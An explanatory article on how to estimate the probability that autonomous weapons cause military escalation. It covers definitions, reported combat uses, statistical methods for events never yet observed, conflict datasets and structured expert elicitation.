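# Estimating the Probability That Autonomous Weapons Cause Escalation: Expert Elicitation, Historical Analogy and Extrapolation

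## What would an escalation probability for autonomous weapons measure?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for more than a decade, and a recurring worry is escalation, meaning that an attack by one, or the speed of combat between them, might start or widen a war. Researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely this is using expert judgement, comparisons with older weapons and accidents, and projections from what AI systems can already do. They can't calculate a rate from past cases because nobody knows of a war that autonomous weapons started or widened on their own.

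Readers can't judge how far to trust an escalation probability until they know how "autonomous weapon", "escalation" and "cause" are defined. Different definitions can move the probability from near zero to certainty.

### Which weapons count

The definition above is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the revised definition, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, if they don't need approval before firing. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

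A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, since a person watches its camera feed and decides whether to strike. Many drones in Ukraine come closer to meeting it: the pilot picks the target, and software flies the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. That gain doesn't require software to choose the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which is harder to classify. Its maker, Anduril, built it to recognise and track targets and to hunt in groups, and it could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone. But the company's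 chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator still makes the final decision. Counting autonomous weapons by what they can do therefore gives a higher total than counting them by how they are used.

Automated defences fit the wording. Once its crew switches it on, a ship's close-in gun selects and fires at incoming missiles. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised weapons of this sort to protect crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks, but barred them from selecting people as targets. Such a gun stays with what it guards and fires at incoming objects, so it has few chances to start a fight. A forecaster who counts these guns has decades of use to study, much more than one who counts only weapons that go out and search for targets.

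Software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for commanders is a separate matter, because a person gives the order. Much of the writing on AI and nuclear war is about these tools, and a probability from that literature does not apply to a drone that picks its own target.

States disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore, among others, want the definition to require that a weapon identify, select and engage targets by itself, while most states hold that selecting already covers identifying. A few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, also insist on the word "lethal". Bruun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to states' differing interests in how much a future agreement would cover. The definition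 also determines which past attacks a forecaster can count.

### What has happened in combat

The Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s, before the debate over autonomous weapons. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's wording. The best-known early case comes from Libya. A 2021 United Nations report said the Libyan government's forces had used the Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, in fighting in 2020. The drones had no data link to an operator when they went after supply convoys and retreating troops, and some analysts concluded that they had chosen their own targets. STM disputes this and says a human operator carries out the weapon's precision strikes. Without a data link, nobody could have called the drones back, but a person may still have chosen the targets before launch.

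The evidence from Ukraine is better, though most of it comes from one side. In 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the number of drones at ten. According to the retelling in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), the drones lost contact with their operators on entering the area, searched for targets and attacked. Destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. Because the operators had lost contact, the evidence for what the drones did consists of these remains and the developers' account.

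The main Russian example is the V2U, a small attack drone first used in February 2025, according to Just Security. Based on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia "has likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. The drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, and they had enough computing power to run perception and decision-making software. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports another interception on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025.

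On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators studied the wreck along with those from several other attacks. They believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* had reached the opposite conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, but these newer findings supersede it.

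Autonomous weapons are in use on a scale that outsiders cannot measure. A weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so its use is hard to verify and easy to deny (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Just Security reads the US directive as authorising no offensive fully autonomous weapons at present, and found no reports of the United States having any. However, the directive does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). By December 2026 the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

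All these weapons except the Harpy appeared in wars already under way, so they offer almost no evidence about how a government would react to an attack with one in peacetime.

### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. A side may see a single bomb on its capital as escalation, but not a doubling of shellfire on an existing front.

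Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple Britain's economy and accepting the risk of bringing in the United States. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces pushed north through Korea, dismissing the chance that China would intervene, and were soon fighting Chinese armies. Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

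In the London case, the first step was an accident, but people decided on all the others. Similarly, if an autonomous weapon sank the wrong ship, ministers and generals would decide on any later steps toward war. Whether the weapon "caused" that war depends on how much weight one gives to the first step.

The first use of a new kind of weapon can also count as escalation itself. Semafor cites analysts who saw the July deaths as crossing a dangerous threshold. If those deaths count as escalation, the probability that autonomous weapons cause escalation is already 1, but that figure does not measure the risk of war between states.

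### Why autonomy might raise the risk

The best-known argument concerns speed. A flash war is a hypothetical exchange between automated systems that escalates faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped make US share prices plunge and recover within minutes. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed uncrewed boats. Software on one boat misidentifies a boat from the other fleet as an attacker and opens fire. The other fleet's boats are programmed to shoot back, and their return fire appears to confirm the mistaken classification. This exchange could repeat several times in seconds, leaving both governments with losses to answer for before officers understand what happened.

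CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objected in 2024 that such claims rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had tested them. The objection does not refute the mechanism, but it means that describing how escalation could happen is not enough to estimate its probability.

A slower version of the argument is about nuclear risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the fear that AI will speed up conventional war so much that a government expects to lose before it has time to think. Even if no autonomous weapon malfunctions, that government might then give local commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them on warning of an attack.

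Machines may also misread signals or send confusing ones. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) cites wargames in which autonomous systems understood signals less well than people did. The best-known exercise of this kind is a RAND Corporation wargame. Sacks adds that engineers struggle to explain why a neural network chose one action over another, and that the United States and China have no settled conventions for what deploying such weapons means.

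The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, describes how malfunctions could cause escalation even if machines make no more mistakes than people. Supervisors are poor at noticing a machine's rare errors, so more errors go uncorrected, and an opponent who sees only the resulting attack may think it was ordered. The standard example of a person catching an error is the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile alarm in 1983.

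Finally, autonomy may make governments more willing to use force. Sacks and The Forge both argue that a government is less restrained when it risks no crews. The Forge cites three incidents. In 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone, bombed the Syrian airbase it had come from, lost an F-16 to Syrian missiles and then struck targets near Damascus. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk; President Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it within an hour of its start, and turned to cyberattacks. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with a US Reaper over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on it. The drones flew under remote control or to a programmed plan, so the incidents are relevant to autonomous weapons only because neither kind of system carries a crew.

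### Why it might lower the risk

Using aircraft without crews may also make escalation less likely. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used wargames and surveys to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. According to The Forge's summary, retaliation was milder when a drone was destroyed.

The two claims can both be true, because one is about how many incidents happen and the other is about how often an incident escalates. In an invented example, ten shootdowns of crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of escalating, give a 65 percent chance of at least one escalation. Forty shootdowns of drones at 4 percent each give an 80 percent chance, so the decade is more dangerous even though each incident is less likely to escalate. With only twenty drone shootdowns, the chance would fall to 56 percent, and drones would have made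 the decade safer.

Better warning could also be stabilising. Horowitz notes that software which recognises a nuclear missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and to spot a false alarm. CSIS argues more generally that uncertainty contributes to crises, so algorithms that reduce it should support deterrence. Both arguments are about sensors and analysis, and they apply to an autonomous weapon only to the extent that it passes what it detects to someone who can use it.

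The argument from restraint is that leaders dislike losing control over escalation and, as Horowitz observes, militaries want weapons that work. He expects most caution from states with a secure second-strike capability (nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate), because they have little reason to accept unreliable automation. He concedes that Russia's interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo is a large exception. States less sure of their forces, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted. This argument too is about nuclear systems. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) makes a similar argument about conventional incidents, based on historical evidence that wars rarely begin without a leader's authorisation. Rivals often step back, as Washington did in 1962 when Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane.

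Sacks adds a case in which autonomy itself is stabilising. A navy blockades a coast with autonomous vessels that will attack any foreign ship within a set distance. If the vessels behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows it, the blockade works as a tripwire that doesn't depend on a captain's nerve. If either condition fails, one or both sides must guess what the vessels will do, and may guess wrong.

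Horowitz finds no empirical evidence to decide between the two camps on nuclear stability, and suggests that both may be right at different times. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount. So a forecast for the first years of deployment could differ sharply from one for twenty years later.

### A question that could be settled

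A probability of escalation is incomplete without at least a defined triggering event and a threshold for what counts as escalation. The triggering event might be the deployment of autonomous weapons, a crisis in which both sides have them, or a mistaken attack. The threshold could be anywhere from a retaliatory shot to the use of nuclear weapons.

The period or number of incidents that an estimate covers matters just as much. If each incident escalates with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one escalation in *n* incidents is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A risk of one in a thousand per incident gives about 10 percent over a hundred incidents and 63 percent over a thousand. Two experts who quote 0.1 percent and 63 percent may therefore agree, if the first means the risk per incident and the second means the risk over a thousand incidents.

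The last item is the comparison. Suppose a certain kind of crisis leads to war 5 percent of the time when people control all the weapons and 6 percent when some are autonomous. The total risk is 6 percent, and autonomy adds one percentage point. Both figures are valid answers to "how dangerous are crises with autonomous weapons?", but only the added risk is relevant to whether to ban them.

No outcome would settle the question "Will autonomous weapons cause a war?" to everyone's satisfaction, but a more specific question could be settled. Suppose that between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, one state's weapon kills a member of another state's armed forces after selecting the target without an operator's approval, and that the two states had not exchanged fire in the previous year. What is the probability that fighting between them kills at least 100 more people within 30 days of the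 first such attack? An international inquiry, or an admission by the state that launched the weapon, must establish how the weapon selected its target.

This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. If no such attack occurs, the forecasts can't be scored. Requiring an inquiry or an admission would also leave some real cases uncounted, because states can deny attacks that leave no logs. The wording also includes attacks that a government intended. Limiting the question to accidental and inadvertent escalation would require evidence of intent, which governments have reasons to hide.

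The comparison also requires an estimate of how probable escalation would have been if a crewed aircraft had made the same attack. Subtracting this estimate from the first gives the risk that autonomy adds once an attack has occurred. Researchers can never check the second estimate against events, because they cannot rerun the same crisis with a crewed aircraft.

### Three routes to a number

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Historical analogy estimates a probability from how similar past cases turned out. Extrapolation uses what AI systems can do now, and how often they fail, to project how they would behave in a crisis.

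All three rely on some idea of the base rate, which is how often an event has occurred among comparable past cases. The cases that a forecaster judges comparable are the reference class. For the three drone incidents in The Forge, the base rate depends on what counts as escalation. It is one in three if escalation means that the injured state struck back with armed force, two in three if the American cyberattacks of 2019 also count, and zero if only full-scale war counts. The Forge picked these incidents to illustrate escalation, so a reference class of every drone that one state has shot down or damaged would probably give a lower figure. For the question about 2027 to 2031, the closest reference class would be peacetime killings of another state's soldiers by weapons that chose their own targets, but no such killings are known.

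## What can be inferred from a record with no such war in it?

Dividing the number of wars that autonomous weapons have started or widened by the number of years of use gives zero. That is a poor estimate of the risk, as it would be for an airline that has never had a fatal crash. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that such a record indicates a low probability but not a probability of zero. The size of that probability depends on how many chances the event has had to happen and on how likely one thought it was before counting them.

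### Three formulas

Let *n* be the number of trials, meaning occasions when the event could have happened, and let *p* be its unknown probability in each trial.

The oldest formula is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that, before any trials, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the event's frequency in the record after adding two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without.

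The Jeffreys estimate starts with more weight on values of *p* close to 0 and close to 1, since many kinds of event almost never happen or almost always do. This is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the record, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1).

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* above which a record of *n* trials without the event would have less than a one in twenty chance of occurring. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that doctors use for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give this shortcut only for *n* above 30. The bound is easy to misuse as a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero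 Events have been Observed*, treat it as a worst case and propose 2/(5*n*) as an estimate of the risk itself.

All of these formulas hold only if *p* is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect another.

### One record, two starting dates

Each calendar year can be treated as a trial, and the event is an autonomous weapon starting or widening a war. The record could begin in 2020, when the Kargu-2 may have chosen its own targets during fighting in Libya, or in about 1980, when navies began to install automated guns against missiles.

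| Start of count | Years without the event | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 12.5% a year | 7.1% a year | 39% a year |
| About 1980 | 46 | 2.1% a year | 1.1% a year | 6.3% a year |

Both rows describe the same history, which contains no such war, but starting the count forty years earlier divides every figure in them by about six. Over five years, Laplace's rule gives a 42 percent chance of at least one such war with the later start and 10 percent with the earlier one. Starting the count with the Harpy in the early 1990s would give a little under 3 percent a year.

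Starting the record with the ship guns includes more evidence, but four decades of purely defensive fire without such a war are weak evidence about drones that fly off to search for targets. If only the drones matter, the later start is better, but the record is then six years long, which is too short to rule out even a very high risk.

### The guess before the first year

The starting date has this much influence because Laplace's rule starts from a high probability. With no trials, 1/(*n* + 2) is one half, so the rule implies a 50 percent chance of an escalation in the first year that anyone used an autonomous weapon, which hardly anyone would have believed in 1980. The Jeffreys estimate also starts from 50 percent.

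*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses the same difficulty in forecasting when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Davidson judged the 50 percent starting probability implausibly high and replaced it with one chosen from comparable cases. In the simplest version of his method, a first-year probability of 1/*X* becomes 1/(*X* + *n*) after *n* years without the event, which is Laplace's rule when *X* = 2.

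Suppose a forecaster in the first year would have put the chance of such a war at 1 in 100. The estimate is 0.94 percent after six years without one and 0.68 percent after 46, so the starting date now hardly matters. The first guess matters a great deal, because starting from 1 in 1,000 makes both estimates about 0.1 percent. Davidson likewise found that the first-trial probability affected his results more than any other input.

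Winkler and colleagues show how a forecaster can base a first estimate on a similar, known risk. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has one. The 3/*n* shortcut puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's risk, which few radiologists would take seriously. If the forecaster instead starts with the old dye's risk and gives it as much weight as data from 28 patients, the estimate after the trial is 0.022 percent, with an upper limit of 0.11 percent. For autonomous weapons, the comparable starting point is the record of attacks and collisions involving weapons that people control.

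Using an upper bound for the crewed case may seem cautious, but it will understate the risk that autonomy adds. Winkler and colleagues met this problem when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The upper bound for the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3 percent using the best estimate.

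### Years, uses and encounters

The choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary, and *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the choice of unit changes the answer. Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of an escalation in the next six years if the six years since 2020 count as one trial, and 46 percent if they count as six. Sevilla and Erdil's replacement puts the chance of no event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, at 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), whatever the unit. The chance of an escalation is then 50 percent over the next six years and 14 percent over the next year. The result still depends on the starting date, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

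The risk of escalation depends on how much the weapons are used, so a forecaster might prefer to count uses rather than years. After 1,000 uses without escalation, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 0.1 percent per use, and the upper bound is 0.3 percent. The yearly risk can be much higher because it also depends on the number of uses next year. If use doubles every year, there will be about as many uses next year as in all earlier years combined. Laplace's rule then gives about a 50 percent chance of escalation next year, whether the record contains a hundred uses or a million. Davidson's forecasts also rose, though only by a factor of two to four, when he counted researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, because he expected both to grow quickly.

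Most recorded uses were also poor tests of the risk because they took place in wars already under way, although a drone that strayed from Ukraine into Poland might still widen that war. If only peacetime attacks on another state's forces count as trials, *n* is 0. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate then both give 50 percent, their starting value, and the upper bound is 100 percent.

The uses are also not independent. A thousand strikes in one war share commanders, an enemy and often software, so they are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If those 1,000 uses came from five wars and each war counts as one trial, the upper bound is 45 percent per war.

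The rate is unlikely to have stayed constant. More states now have these weapons, the weapons do more without human help, and fleets of them may soon patrol near each other in peacetime. Suppose the risk has grown by the same amount each year, so that the sixth year carried six times the risk of the first. The upper bound for the seventh year is then 73 percent, compared with 39 percent under a constant rate. With the count starting in 1980, the same assumption raises the bound for next year from 6.3 to 12 percent. The risk could also fall, if engineers fix faults or rivals agree on rules for encounters at sea. An empty record is compatible with all of these paths, so it can't distinguish them.

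The true count may also be higher than zero. People could easily miss that a machine's own choice of target had started a war, especially if the weapon left no log and its owner blamed the other side. If investigators would recognise only half of such cases, the upper bound for the 46-year record doubles to about 13 percent.

### Near misses

When an event is too rare to count, safety analysts often count near misses instead. For accidental wars, most of the evidence on near misses concerns nuclear weapons, and the estimates based on it are of nuclear risk.

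In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter on assessing the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, Booker writes that experts don't know the number or nature of nuclear close calls, some of which never received wide publicity. Governments have reasons to keep quiet about false alarms in their own warning systems. Political scientists also disagree about what the known cases mean. Kenneth Waltz concluded that deterrence works and will go on working, while Scott Sagan concluded from the same history that it is prone to fail.

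Two people without any bias could have this disagreement, which Booker attributes to wishful thinking. Every additional near miss is evidence both that trouble is frequent and that people manage to stop it. The yearly probability of war by this route is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a war. Take an invented record of ten near misses in 46 years and no war. Laplace's rule gives each near miss a 1 in 12 chance of becoming a war, which makes the yearly probability 1.8 percent. If newly opened archives added thirty near misses to the record, near misses would be four times as common, but the chance of each becoming a war would fall to 1 in 42, so the yearly probability would rise only to 2.1 percent. Under-reporting therefore distorts this kind of estimate less than one might expect, but only because near misses add so little to it.

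The ten cases would be more informative if analysts could say how close each one came to war. If each had carried an even chance of war, the odds of getting through all ten without one would be about 1 in 1,000, so an estimate that high is hard to defend. With a 10 percent chance each, the odds of no war are 35 percent, and with a 1 percent chance each they are 90 percent. Ten cases without a war therefore can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 1 percent risk.

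Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that they know of no accidental war, and that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. (The mistaken bombing of London in 1940 is an exception, if accidents in the middle of a war count.) They add that nuclear-armed states have spent vast sums on preventing unintended escalation. The record therefore reflects those precautions and applies only partly to autonomous weapons. In some nuclear cases, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, a person doubted the computer's warning before anyone fired. An autonomous weapon attacks without giving a person that chance. People can still prevent escalation after the attack, so the nuclear near misses are better evidence about the later steps toward war than about the initial attack.

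Near misses involving autonomous weapons themselves would be more relevant but are harder to collect. If a drone without a data link locks on to the wrong ship and then loses it, nobody may find out. A military that does find out has little reason to tell its rivals that its weapons nearly attacked them by mistake.

### What the conflict datasets record

Political scientists' datasets of confrontations between states are the obvious place to look for a counterpart to the old dye's known risk. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, with separate entries for individual incidents from 1993 onward. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* contains 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. It includes a state when its leaders see a threat to basic values,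 limited time to respond and a higher probability of fighting.

Researchers can use such data to estimate how often conflicts in general get worse. According to a summary of *Only the Dead* (2019) by Ohio State University's Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that if states go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that at least one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle. If the wars are independent, that is roughly 1 chance in 360 per war. He also found no change over time in the probability that a small war becomes a very big one. Since weapons changed enormously over the same period, new technology may matter less to escalation than its critics fear. Very big wars may also be too rare for a change to be detectable.

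The threshold in Braumoeller's figure is far above anything in the debate about drones. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, come closer to the first hours of an incident. For 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, they coded three moves as violent or non-violent: the act that set off the crisis, the target's response and the challenger's reply. They tested 18 predictions about when states respond non-violently to violent or non-violent moves, and the data supported five. For example, states were more likely to respond non-violently to a non-violent challenge when the challenger had high military spending or many allies. Beardsley and colleagues find it unsurprising that so many predictions failed, because the 300 crises are spread thinly over eight possible sequences of moves. Dividing the crises further by autonomy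 would leave some groups empty.

It would also require information that nobody has coded. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023), which reworks the disputes data, sorts events into types such as border violations, blockades, seizures and attacks. It has no code for accidents, for the kind of weapon or for whether a person controlled it. Beardsley and colleagues recorded whether a response was violent, but not what carried it out. Accidents may be missing altogether, because the Correlates of War Project's definition covers force "explicitly directed" at another state, and it is doubtful whether an attack that nobody ordered qualifies.

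Even a general escalation rate has to be extracted with some care. Gibler and Miller warn that the same data include the Cuban Missile Crisis and clashes over goats and mules that had wandered across a border, so an average over all events mixes very unequal risks. Counting how often the target struck back can also mislead. Gibler and Miller's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023) describes an ambush that the victims fight off with deadly force. Under the coding rules, the victims' state has taken no military action, so the case looks like an attack without a reply. If researchers cannot establish who started the shooting, they code the same fight as a clash involving both sides. Fights between uncrewed fleets, with no witnesses on board, could often end up in that category.

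Errors in the data also change the rate. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends deleting 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total, because they were duplicates, contained no codable military incident or otherwise failed the project's criteria. If none of the deleted disputes had escalated, a 5 percent escalation rate would rise to 5.9 percent, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties here.

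Selection is a bigger problem. An incident that both governments ignore never becomes a crisis, so the share of crises that turn violent overstates how often incidents do. The International Crisis Behavior Project also distributes a set of "near crises", which helps somewhat. Challengers have usually weighed the other side's known strength before provoking it, as Beardsley and colleagues note. A drone malfunctions at random, and it might hit a much stronger state, or one that is already tense, that no government would have chosen to provoke. The historical rate could be too high or too low for such cases.

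With those reservations, a forecaster can use the general rate as Winkler and colleagues used the old dye. Suppose that 5 percent of comparable incidents with crewed weapons escalated, and that the forecaster gives this figure the weight of 20 incidents. With no peacetime attacks by autonomous weapons on record, the estimate for the first one is 5 percent. After ten such attacks without escalation, it would fall to 3.3 percent, whereas Laplace's rule would give 8.3 percent. Historical data can supply the 5 percent, but the forecaster has to choose the weight by judging how closely an attack by an autonomous weapon resembles one by a crewed aircraft or ship.

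## How are probabilities drawn from experts?

These probabilities usually come from experts, and how an organiser asks for them affects the answer. The quickest way is to email fifty specialists, ask each for the probability that autonomous weapons will start a war, and average the replies. Formal elicitation takes weeks or months longer. The organiser first settles what the question means, then keeps the experts from influencing one another until each has answered.

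Booker, writing about the failure of nuclear deterrence, considers a mailed questionnaire the worst setting for elicitation, because the organiser learns least about the experts' reasoning and the potential for bias is greatest. She prefers face-to-face interviews led by two people, one who knows the subject and one who knows elicitation. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, also advise against posting questionnaires to a long list of experts and hoping that enough reply.

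### From a question to an estimate

The organiser begins by defining the event. Booker gives the example of two experts who both think it highly likely that someone will use a nuclear weapon within ten years. One has terrorists in mind and the other a war between states, and each considers the other's scenario unlikely, so they appear to agree but have answered different questions. Booker suspects that this happened in the Lugar survey on nuclear attack, which left the attacker and the word "attack" undefined and drew answers from 0 to 100 percent. The earlier question about 100 deaths within 30 days was worded to avoid this ambiguity.

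*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the remaining steps. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol grew out of Australian work on biosecurity, and researchers later tested it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12.

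Experts then train on questions that resolve quickly, such as tomorrow's weather or a share price, so that they can compare their stated confidence with the results. Even a little training can help, though Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) note in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* that it is unclear how soon experts need retraining.

Each expert then studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people consider evidence against their own view before they settle on a figure. An expert might answer 0.2 percent, 8 percent and 2 percent.

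When experts estimate a quantity, such as the number of target-recognition errors in 1,000 flights, they also say how sure they are that the true value lies in their range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 40 errors, with a range of 30 to 60 and 50 percent confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from 40 to each end by 80/50 to get an 80 percent range of 24 to 72. Hemming and colleagues don't ask for this confidence level when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because experts would have to give the probability that their probability is right.

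After the first round, the organiser shows everyone the answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true figure higher or lower. The experts then make a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, since the discussion is meant to expose misread questions and let them share evidence. In one exercise, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Every expert except one gave 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the outlier, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

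*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the older Delphi method, in which experts also explain their answers and revise them over several rounds, but the organisers hope for consensus. Booker warns that people may give way to an authority, or agree just to end a long meeting. Such agreement would hide real uncertainty about escalation. Some evidence supports discussion without forced agreement. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones, and that the discussion round improved both.

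### Who counts as an expert

Few people know weapons engineering, AI and crisis diplomacy well. An engineer may know how often a drone's software mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, but not how a government would respond if the drone sank the fishing boat. A former ambassador may have the opposite problem. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA to estimate other risks from AI. They found so few experts who span AI and a particular risk that they are exploring language models as additional estimators. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) suggest considering separate panels when a question crosses disciplines. Engineers could estimate how often weapons attack the wrong target, and diplomats could estimate what would follow.

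Reputation is a poor way to choose experts. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched their experience and publications, but not their accuracy. Hemming and colleagues therefore choose people mainly for their ability to understand the question, and then for variety in age, background and specialty.

Booker adds that the panel should represent the opposing camps in a field. Her example of a badly designed panel is a nuclear one drawn only from Washington, or only from people with strong views against nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons, the camps include campaigners for a ban and companies that sell the weapons, and both have a stake in the answer. The people who know the real failure rates often work for manufacturers or armed forces, which may forbid them to share what they know.

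A large panel can also contain few independent opinions. If eight of twelve members formed their views from the same RAND wargame, averaging their answers counts that wargame eight times. Booker recommends asking experts how they reached their answers, partly to detect such overlap.

### What distorts the answers

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Plous's *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

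Between 1985 and 1987 Plous tried a similar test with more than 2,000 people, on the probability of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He first asked some whether the chance was above or below 1 percent, and others whether it was above or below 90 or 99 percent. People who had seen the low number then gave lower estimates than those who had seen no number, and people who had seen a high number gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues did not appear to protect people from this effect.

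Professionals are susceptible too. In another experiment that Plous describes, estate agents toured a house and received information packets that differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $149,900 appraised the house at $128,754 on average, and those who saw $119,900 appraised it at $114,204. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations. An escalation survey that quotes an earlier estimate could have the same effect, which is one reason Hemming and colleagues withhold background material until after the first round.

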